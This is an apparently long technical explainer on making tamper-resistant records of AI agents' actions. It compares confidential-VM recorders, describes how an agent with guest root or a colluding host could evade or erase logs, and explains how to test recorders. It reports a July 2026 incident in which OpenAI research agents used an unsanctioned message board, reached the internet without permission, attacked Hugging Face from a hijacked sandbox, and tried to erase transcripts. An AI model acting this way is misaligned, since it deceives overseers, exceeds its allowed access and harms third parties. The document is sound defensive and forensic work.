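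Because the log is kept in memory, the owner has to collect the entries before the reserved area is full. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that 1 GB is typically enough for a day, but in their test, memcached generated 61,000 entries per second. At 300 bytes each, these would fill 1 GB in less than a minute. A hostile host could also switch the machine off before the owner collected anything.

A builder should therefore send the entries out continuously. The design includes an encrypted channel to the owner for this purpose, but the prototype did not yet implement the encryption.

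### 00SEVen: an inspector that answers to the owner

Schwarz and Rossow wanted to let the owner of a confidential virtual machine perform the introspection that the host no longer can. They placed a small inspection program at the highest privilege level and moved the guest's operating system one level down. The owner connects to this program from a separate computer, checks its attestation report and sends requests over an encrypted connection. The host forwards the messages but cannot read or alter them.

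The inspector can read all of the guest's memory and the saved registers, and it can pause the operating system during an analysis. To pause the operating system, the inspector sends the hypervisor a request to stop running it, then changes a setting in the saved registers that prevents the processor from resuming it. A dishonest host therefore can't restart the guest before the analysis ends.

In one test, the owner searched for the process behind a suspicious network connection. The inspector supplied the list of processes and their open files, and the remote search took a median of 122 milliseconds. If a cloud provider noticed customers.csv being uploaded, the company could use the same method to find the process responsible. If the process had already ended, the search might find nothing, because 00SEVen inspects a machine's current state and does not keep a history.

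It can also stop the guest when something tries to read or write a chosen page. With the owner's software on the same computer and an encrypted connection, each stop took about 0.76 milliseconds, compared with 0.013 milliseconds for a conventional tool on an unprotected guest. That delay is acceptable for monitoring a page that should never change, but far too long for recording everything an agent does. A record of opened files would require stopping the guest at calls to chosen kernel functions, which the prototype could not do.

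The semantic gap also remains, because attestation shows that the bytes came from the guest's memory but not that they are truthful.

Schwarz and Rossow assume that whoever controls the guest's operating system does not also control the host. If an agent breaks out of one guest and takes over the host, this assumption fails for any other guest the agent controls there. The host could delay the inspector and warn the agent, which could then remove the traces before the pause took effect. The owner could notice a long delay, but Schwarz and Rossow acknowledge that a short one could pass for normal network variation.

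### Airlock: a second protected machine

Airlock puts the recorder and the agent in separate confidential virtual machines on the same computer. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent has full control of its own virtual machine, including the kernel, and that the host is hostile and may cooperate with the agent. These assumptions are much harsher than those for 00SEVen.

The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It communicates through a socket device and stores data through a file device, and the recorder's machine operates both. A request to open a file or contact a server therefore passes through software that the agent does not control, and that software checks the request against the user's policy.

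The two machines exchange data through shared memory that the host cannot read. Each machine first gives the Realm Management Monitor a policy that identifies the other by its measurement. If the policies match, the firmware maps the shared memory into only those two machines. It also removes any memory that the agent's machine shared with the host and prevents it from sharing more. Neither the agent nor the host can change the policy afterwards.

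The machines also need to notify each other when data is waiting. The host normally delivers these notifications, so it could observe or forge them. Abdollahi and colleagues changed the firmware to deliver them directly. Some contact with the host remains, however, and an agent could use small details of it, such as timing, to pass information to a cooperating host without the message appearing in the record.

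### What the ledger records

Airlock keeps four kinds of record:

- Policies: each network or file policy that it loads, with a digest.
- File decisions: what the agent's machine asked to do with a file, and whether the policy allowed it.
- Connections: each new connection that the agent's sandbox opens, with its destination.
- Outgoing traffic: each connection and name lookup that leaves the recorder's machine.

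Recording both the connections the sandbox requests and those that leave the computer lets an investigator compare them. The ledger records every file creation, renaming and deletion, but combines reads and writes into one record per open file.

In the sales example, the ledger would show that the agent's machine opened customers.csv and later connected to the upload server. It would not show that the script sent that file, because the network records contain only metadata. As with an ordinary shared folder, the process number would be unreliable and the ledger could miss cached reads.

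The recorder links the records in a hash chain and groups them into batches. By default, it deposits a batch in Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger every two seconds and stores the signed receipt. Each deposit contains the root of a Merkle tree, as many of the records as fit within 8 KiB, and a count of the rest. If the records were 512 bytes each, like those in *Agent Flight Recorder*, at most 16 would fit. During a burst, the full text of many records would exist only on the recorder's disk.

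When nothing else happens, the recorder writes a "still running" entry every ten seconds.

### Which actions wait

Airlock holds each new HTTPS connection (the encrypted kind that most websites use) until the ledger has accepted its record, because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the computer. For these connections, the recorder deposits the batch immediately instead of waiting out the two seconds.

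File accesses, unencrypted web requests and name lookups go ahead at once, and their records follow in the next regular batch. To limit what an agent can send out without waiting, the operator could block unencrypted requests and restrict which names the agent may look up. Even with HTTPS, the agent has to wait only when it opens a connection, so it could send a second upload over the same connection without waiting.

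In the tests, each new HTTPS connection was delayed by 259 milliseconds on average. Most of this was spent waiting for the outside ledger, which had a median response time of 213 milliseconds. An average task opened 14.6 such connections, mainly to call the model, for a total delay of 3.8 seconds. Recording a file request took about a microsecond, or 0.07 seconds per task. If every file request had also waited for the ledger, the busiest run, with 236,000 file requests, would have taken more than half a day.

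### Tying the log to known software

The outside ledger accepts entries only from the holder of a particular private key. A valid entry therefore shows which key someone used, but not whether the genuine recorder used it. An operator could give the same type of key to a modified recorder that leaves out connections the operator wants to hide.

Airlock closes this gap with attestation. When the recorder's machine starts, it puts two digests into its attestation report, one of the key's certificate and one of an identifier for that start. The recorder writes the report as the first entry in its chain, and every later deposit identifies the same start.

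A regulator can then work through the evidence in order:

1. The processor maker's certificates confirm that the report is genuine.
2. The measurement in the report matches the reviewed recorder and its policy for the connection to the agent's machine.
3. The digest in the report matches the key that wrote the deposits.
4. The records match the digests in those deposits.

Copying a genuine report to the start of a forged log would not work, because the forged entries would use a different key or refer to a different start. However, if an attacker took over the genuine recorder, the false entries they then wrote would pass all four checks.

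The regulator should also consider who runs the ledger. If the agent runs in Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft controls both the host and the ledger service. This is reasonable when the suspect is Microsoft's customer, but a reader who distrusts Microsoft would want a witness outside Microsoft.

### The measurements and their limits

No processor with Arm CCA was commercially available at the time, so Abdollahi and colleagues checked that the software worked in a QEMU simulation and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+ development board. The board lacks the hardware that enforces CCA's protection, so a software layer imitates the protected side. The results are only estimates of speed and don't show that real hardware would withstand an attack. The researchers base their case for security on an analysis of the design, not on attempts to break the prototype.

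| Measurement | Comparison system | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two protected machines, median | 38.5 microseconds, through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
| 64-byte message and reply, median | 35.3 microseconds, within one machine | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256 KB message and reply, median | 171.8 microseconds, within one machine | 374.5 microseconds |
| Socket throughput | Two programs within one machine | 51–70% lower |
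| Small writes that a program forces to disk | Direct access to the disk | 35% lower throughput |
| Complete task, mean | 85.7 seconds, with agent and supervisor in one machine | 91.4 seconds, or 95.0 with the ledger |

The large drop in socket throughput is less serious for an agent than it sounds, because Airlock still transferred at least 4.1 gigabits per second, which is faster than many internet connections. Most file operations lost no more than 14% of their performance. The paper's abstract gives a general figure of under 15% for this loss, but that leaves out forced writes, which took 2.5 times as long with Airlock as without it. An agent working with a database may make many forced writes.

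The researchers ran 12 complete benchmark tasks six times each in every configuration. Tasks took about 11% longer overall with Airlock. Calls to the model took over 70% of the time, which hides much of Airlock's overhead. Local work alone took 33% longer per task. The 11% figure is a rough estimate because the agent took different numbers of steps on different runs. For example, tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% faster with Airlock because the agent took fewer steps.

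CCA protects memory but not stored files, so a hostile host could replace the recorder's disk with an older copy. The test did not include protection against this, which a real installation might need. Abdollahi and colleagues separately tried a file system that detects such a replacement. On the board, it cut the read speed for large blocks from 112 to 14 MB per second, even without Airlock. They attribute the slowdown to the board's lack of the encryption hardware found in current Arm processors.

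| | Veil | 00SEVen | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Higher privilege level in the same machine | Higher privilege level in the same machine | A second protected machine |
| Evidence | The guest kernel's audit entries | Memory and registers at chosen moments | File requests, connections and name lookups |
| If an agent gains guest root | Earlier entries stay sound, later ones may be false | Memory readings are genuine but may mislead | Records of what crosses the boundary stay sound |
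| If the host helps the agent | The host can destroy entries that nobody has collected | The host can delay an inspection while the agent removes traces | Some hidden channels to the host remain |
| Measured cost | 1.4–18.7% on five programs | 69–204 milliseconds for typical remote checks | Tasks about 11% longer, on a development board |
| Platform | SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP | Prototype for Arm CCA |

Airlock provides the best evidence of what left the agent's machine, while Veil provides more detail about what happened inside it. A builder could combine them in principle, but not with the existing prototypes. Abdollahi and colleagues expect SEV-SNP to be harder to support than TDX. For SEV-SNP, they suggest using privilege levels instead of a second machine.

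### What remains trusted

Moving the recorder into a protected machine removes the host from the trusted computing base but adds the processor's protection features and their firmware to it. *SoK* lists the security processor's firmware and the processor's microcode, its lowest-level software, among the parts that AMD's protection depends on. Processor makers can update both, so a reader should check which versions the recorder's machine used.

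Airlock also depends on the modified Realm Management Monitor and on everything in the recorder's machine, including a full Linux kernel. An agent can send malformed requests to the socket and file devices to try to exploit a flaw there. The recorder's machine exposes far less to the agent than a whole host does, but attestation would not detect a successful attack of this kind.

Protected memory can also leak information through side channels, which are indirect signs such as how long an operation takes. *SNPeek* presents a tool for measuring these leaks and states that confidential virtual machines leave software developers to deal with them. If a recorder leaked its signing key this way, an attacker could sign false entries.

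### Physical attacks on the hardware

Physical attacks are a more serious concern when the suspected party owns the computer. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that an attacker with physical access can extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from machines protected by TDX or SEV-SNP. Two attacks published shortly before, Battering RAM and Wiretap, worked only on older DDR4 memory.

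An operator with a stolen attestation key could produce a valid report for a recorder that never ran in a protected machine. Deposits already in an outside ledger would stay unchanged, but a reader could no longer tell what software had written them.

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because SEV-SNP was never meant to cover physical attacks. Intel also published an advisory. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat such hardware is supposed to withstand.

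AMD did document this limit, and it matters little to a customer who trusts a cloud provider's physical security but worries about its software. Schneier's objection matters much more to a regulator examining a laboratory's own servers, because the laboratory's staff can open the machines at any time. Airlock would not solve this problem, because its threat model also excludes physical attacks.

The regulator can reduce the risk by requiring the laboratory to run the recorder in someone else's data centre. The laboratory would then control the software but not the hardware. The data centre's owner would have little reason to falsify the record, and neither party could easily forge it without the other's help.

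### When the added cost is justified

The software company with the coding agent does not need these methods for its own investigations. Its engineers trust the host's owner, and a recorder on the host with copies on a separate server is simpler and captures more detail. But if the company already uses confidential machines to keep customers' data from a cloud provider, it loses introspection from the host, and a protected log like Veil's would restore some of the missing detail.

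A protected recorder has a clearer benefit for a laboratory testing dangerous models, because an agent that takes over the host could stop the recorder but could not rewrite its memory or use its keys. That protection is worth a delay of a few seconds per task. Building and maintaining the system is a bigger drawback, since Airlock needs modified firmware that an ordinary cloud customer cannot install.

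Until something like Airlock is available, the laboratory could run the recorder in an SEV-SNP machine on a second computer and send the agent's network traffic through the recorder. A regulator could then verify the recorder's software by attestation, but would not get a record of file accesses. The agent's host could also route traffic around the recorder. To limit this, the recorder should hold the only credentials for the model and other important services, so that traffic that bypasses it cannot use those services.

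The added cost is easiest to justify when an outsider will rely on the record, the operator has a motive to falsify it, and no independent party already logs the same actions. If every important action passes through a mail gateway or a bank that keeps its own records, those records may settle a dispute more cheaply. If the regulator needs attestation, it should agree with the laboratory before the first run on which measurements to accept, who will house the recorder, and who will run the ledger.

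## Testing the recorder and using its record after an incident

Attestation can show a regulator which recorder ran, but not how many of the agent's actions it missed. To find that out, the operator has to perform known actions and check whether they appear in the record.

### A script of known actions

The operator first writes down what the recorder should cover, such as every outbound connection, every file request in the shared folder and every tool call. A program in the guest then performs several hundred actions of these kinds. Each has its own random code in its file name or web address, so the operator can find its entry without matching timestamps. The harness keeps the list of actions outside the guest, and a test server logs each request it receives. Without the server's log, a connection that failed inside the guest would look like one that the recorder missed.

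The test script should include cases where recorders tend to fail, because an easy script makes a recorder look more reliable than it is. Such cases include a program that ends within milliseconds, a background job that acts after its tool call has returned, and a second upload over a connection that is already open. The operator should run the script once with ordinary user rights and once as root in the guest.

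Some actions may be missing from the record, and some entries may have the wrong details. An entry that matches no action may be background traffic, but the operator should still find its source, because it could be a duplicate or come from a program nobody knew was running.

Next, the operator repeats the script while the guest compiles a large project, then with as many guests as the host will ever run at once. The operator then keeps raising the load until entries go missing, which shows how close normal work comes to that limit. The result holds only for the version and settings tested, so an update to either requires a new test.

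### Stopping the recorder on purpose

A laboratory that intends to stop the guest whenever recording stops should test this. A program in the guest can count upward by one, sending ten numbers a second to the test server, while the operator kills the recorder. If the record ends at 600 and the last number the server receives is 640, an agent would have had four seconds to act unrecorded. If the server keeps receiving numbers, the guest is still running.

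The operator should repeat this test with the recorder frozen instead of killed, with its disk full, and with its link to the log store cut. A supervising program that only checks whether the recorder's process exists won't detect a freeze. After each restart, the record should contain an entry that marks the gap.

### Clocks, sequence numbers and signs of life

To test the clocks, the operator sets the guest's clock an hour ahead and performs a known action. The time the host records for that action should match the test server's to within a fraction of a second. The operator should also check that the sequence numbers have no gaps and that the regular "still running" entries arrive on time.

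| What the data show | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Every action of one kind is missing, even on an idle machine | No rule or probe covers it |
| Misses come in runs, and only under load | A buffer overflowed |
| Only very short processes are missing | The recorder checks at intervals |
| Everything from one guest is missing | Nobody connected that guest to the recorder |
| Sequence numbers jump | Entries disappeared after the recorder numbered them |
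| Sequence numbers are unbroken, but a known action is missing | The recorder lost the event before numbering it, or never observed it |
| One number appears twice | The recorder sent an entry again, or two programs share a counter |
| Numbers start again from 1 | The recorder restarted |
| A reply has an earlier time than its request | Two clocks disagree |
| Many entries share exactly the same time | The recorder stamps entries on delivery, not when the event happens |
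| Signs of life stop and later resume | The recorder stalled or lost its link to storage |
| Signs of life continue, but known actions are missing | The program that writes the log works, but it no longer receives events |

The final row often misleads people, because a "still running" entry proves only that the program that writes it is running. A better check is to have a small program in the guest request a page from the test server every minute, since the entry for each request has to travel the whole path from the guest to the log. An agent with guest root could imitate or stop that program, so this check is only meant to catch accidental faults.

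### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the script performs 1,000 actions and the recorder misses three. The measured miss rate is 0.3%, but another 1,000 actions might produce one miss or six. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The standard exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds the two ends separately:

P(3 or more misses) = 0.025 when the true rate is 0.06%

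P(3 or fewer misses) = 0.025 when the true rate is 0.87%

So the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.87%. An agent that produces 5 events per second produces 432,000 a day, and the recorder might be missing between about 270 and 3,800 of them.

If the recorder misses nothing, the miss rate still need not be zero. With a true rate of p, the chance of 1,000 actions without a miss is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit:

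p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = about 0.3%

If a test has no misses, an operator can estimate the upper limit on the recorder's miss rate by dividing 3 by the number of actions tested. To claim a miss rate below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 actions without a miss, and to claim one below 0.01%, about 30,000.

These calculations assume that one miss doesn't make another more likely, which is often untrue. An overflowing buffer can lose a hundred entries in a row. If the operator ran the 1,000 actions as ten bursts of 100, and the recorder tends to either capture a burst completely or lose entries from it, the test has only ten independent results. Ten clean bursts are compatible with a recorder that loses entries in 26% of bursts. The operator should run many separate bursts and report both the number that lost entries and the overall miss rate.

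None of these figures accounts for an adversary who chooses which actions go unrecorded. If the recorder missed 0.3% of actions at random, it would capture every step of a ten-step attack about 97% of the time and would almost never miss all ten. But an agent that finds a route the recorder doesn't observe can take all ten steps along it. The script would still measure a 0.3% miss rate, because whoever wrote it didn't know about that route.

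The operator can look for such routes by asking a skilled person, or another agent, to do something in the guest that leaves no entry. If they succeed, the recorder has a fault. Their failure is some reassurance, but the operator can't calculate a miss rate from it.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Investigators of the July 2026 incident had no list of known actions to check the records against. They had to reconstruct what happened from material that several parties held, some of it in places the agents had controlled.

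Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed the break-in when a system that uses language models to sort security alerts connected several signals. The company could tell that an autonomous system of agents was responsible, but not which model powered it.

Hugging Face published a timeline on 27 July. The replay page for its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a total of 17,613 actions over about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. According to the summary reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had taken over a code sandbox outside both OpenAI and Hugging Face and worked from there. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox, then matched them with its own platform logs.

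The agents had root in the outside sandbox, so its logs were in-guest logs that they could have edited. An entry is much stronger evidence if it matches one in Hugging Face's own logs. The sandbox logs are the only evidence of anything that happened solely there. Hugging Face recovered only some of these logs, so 17,613 counts only the actions it could reconstruct. The total number of actions the agents took is unknown, so nobody can calculate a miss rate.

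The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) peak at 7,677 actions on 11 July. METR found the same peak day in messages and transcripts from OpenAI, which supports the timeline well because the two datasets came from different companies. The counts include 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, but OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 to 13 July. The 17,613 recovered actions were therefore not all on Hugging Face's machines, since more than a quarter came before the break-in.

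Hugging Face also had difficulty analysing its logs. It first sent them to commercial language models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days and kept the stolen credentials in the logs on its systems. An operator who expects to analyse a large log with AI should choose and test such a model before an incident.

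### The material OpenAI supplied

METR and its colleague from Redwood Research had the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face lacked, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. But they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and they couldn't question the research model that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The way OpenAI selected transcripts affected what METR could find. OpenAI found the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, which was more likely to turn up agents that took part in the attack than those that only talked about it. After METR pointed out the limits of its data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a search for the name of the message board. This was an improvement, but the search could still miss an agent that used only some other channel. OpenAI estimated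 that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the package service. That estimate was consistent with METR's understanding, but METR did not check it carefully.

METR put the share of activity it had captured at a little over 90%. The rest was missing because its collection lacked some agents and some transcripts had gaps. The agents it did collect accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. METR attributed the gaps partly to container resets, which erased recent entries, and some transcripts also seemed to end early.

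METR's sample of 100 messages gives only a rough estimate. If 90 had led back to a transcript, the 95% interval would run from about 82% to 95%. The estimate also can't be used to determine whether the missing material recorded ordinary activity. Some agents tried to cause resets to erase parts of their transcripts. METR saw no sign that they succeeded by 13 July, but a successful reset could have removed the evidence.

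METR also had to trust the model that read the transcripts. Most transcripts were very long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, with free credits from OpenAI that they valued at about $400,000. One of the model's agents overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The same model had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected any.

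Investigators can test an AI analyst in much the same way as they test a recorder. They can add known events to a copy of the transcripts, count how many the analyst finds, and apply the same statistics. Using a second model from another developer would also help, since it is less likely to miss the same events as the first.

### Disagreement about motive

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the evaluation's solutions. But METR concluded from the agents' reasoning and messages that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many of them already believed their tasks were impossible.

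Searching for solutions and searching for details of the scorer can involve the same commands, so the actions alone don't show which an agent was doing. METR had better evidence because it also had the agents' reasoning. That reasoning is still the agents' own account, though, and METR warned that its AI analysts may have presented it too charitably. The conclusion about the main motive is probably right, but it wouldn't justify ruling out other motives.

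### Copies in public places

The agents left some of their material on public websites, where people with no access to either company could collect it. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026), a security company describes two public repositories that the agents used for storage. The company listed 544 files and other objects and retrieved 510 of them. The upload times cover less than nine hours, about 8% of the campaign. The files included tools well beyond what a search for solutions required, and the company found nothing in them to distinguish the agents from an attacker with broader aims.

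More material turned up in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reconstructs more than 80,000 pieces of code and data from public web links that the agents had created. Hugging Face confirmed that the pieces matched its own findings and called them duplicates of material it already knew about, though it hadn't known about this list of links. The links had stayed public for over two months.

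| Record | Good evidence of | What it leaves open | Whom a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's reconstruction | Actions that also appear in its platform logs | The total number of actions and the agents' motives | Hugging Face and, for actions inside the outside sandbox, logs that the agents could edit |
| METR's investigation | How the agents cooperated and what reasons they wrote down | Later activity, and whether the missing part was ordinary | OpenAI for the data, and METR and its AI analysts for the reading |
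| SC Media's files | What the agents stored in two repositories on one evening | The rest of the campaign | The security company, though other researchers can obtain the files |
| Swarm traces' links | Code that the agents prepared | Whether each piece of code ran | The researchers' decoding, which others can check in part |

The public material is valuable mainly because neither company selected it. The agents decided what to put in it, so it can't show that the companies' records are complete, but it could have exposed a serious contradiction.

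### Recording an event and noticing it

OpenAI had signs of the problem long before it connected its agents to Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams observed agents using an unsanctioned message board and reaching the internet without permission. Responders following up the alert on 27 June recognised that agents were using the package service to exchange messages. Another alert on 5 July led to the discovery that the service had been taken over.

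Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the message board existed or why the communication mattered, and the evaluations resumed. A better recorder would not have fixed this, because responders had already found the message board two weeks before the break-in, but the information didn't reach anyone who understood its importance and could stop the evaluation. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

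The alert on 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and concerned separate activity in OpenAI's own systems. While following it up, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with another company. It contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account. Neither company's records had been enough to identify the agents as the attackers, but together they made the connection clear.

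An operator can use a drill to measure how quickly staff notice an incident, separately from how quickly the recorder logs it. A test guest does something that should raise an alarm, such as scanning the internal network, when few staff are working. The operator then notes when the recorder wrote the entry, when the alarm went off, when a person read it, and when someone with the authority to stop the agent made a decision. Attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

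Old transcripts are also useful for testing a monitor. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks an agent's risky tool calls, on transcripts from the incident and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but a fair test should also count how often the reviewer flags harmless runs, because people start to ignore an alarm that goes off too often.

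### Making the record credible to an outsider

A court or regulator will want to know how a log got from the recorder to the person presenting it. The chain of custody lists everyone who held the log, when they received it, and what they did with it. Whoever first collects the log should calculate a digest, make a copy for analysis, and leave the original alone. Each recipient can then recalculate the digest to check that the log hasn't changed. If a compromised machine held the log before anyone collected it, the chain of custody should list that machine, because a digest can detect only changes made after it was calculated.

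The operator should also document the method well enough for someone else to repeat it. This means keeping the recorder's version and settings, the results of the tests with known actions, the number of dropped events, and the exact searches that selected the evidence. METR's report is a good model because it describes its searches, its sampling and the errors METR found in its own analysis. It also helps if someone with no stake in the dispute holds copies, particularly if that person received them before the dispute began.

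In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that a record is what its presenter claims. The presenter can meet this standard by describing the system that produced the record and using the tests with known actions to show that it gives accurate results. Since December 2017, a qualified person can often do this in a written certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which the person usually verifies by comparing digests. The presenter must notify the other side, which can challenge the certificate.

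A certificate establishes where a record came from but doesn't prove that everything in it is true. It also doesn't settle hearsay objections, which challenge the use of statements people made outside court. Federal courts generally hold that output a machine produces without human input isn't hearsay, because no person made the statement. A user's messages in a transcript are a person's statements, so they may need a separate legal basis to be admitted.

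In August 2025, the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standards for expert testimony. The rule would apply when a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. A plain list of connections would probably not fall under this rule, but an AI system's finding that a particular agent led an attack probably would. The rule is not yet in force, but investigators who rely on AI analysis would be wise to keep the prompts, the outputs and records of their own checks.

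Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 12 doesn't specify where the recorder must sit or require tamper-evident storage, so an operator could comply with a log kept inside the virtual machine, which would be weak evidence in a dispute.

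These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A coding agent usually isn't high-risk. The Act also excludes most research and testing before a system reaches the market, so a laboratory's internal hacking evaluation would probably fall outside Article 12.

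Six months is still a sensible minimum for operators outside the rules. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack 55 days after one of its teams saw the early warning signs in May, and investigators were still finding new material in September. For the 1,000 agents that produce 221 GB of entries a day, six months of logs would take about 40 TB. Once an operator expects a lawsuit or an official investigation, it should suspend automatic deletion. Under the US rules of civil procedure, a court can penalize a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence, though the most severe penalties require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of that evidence.
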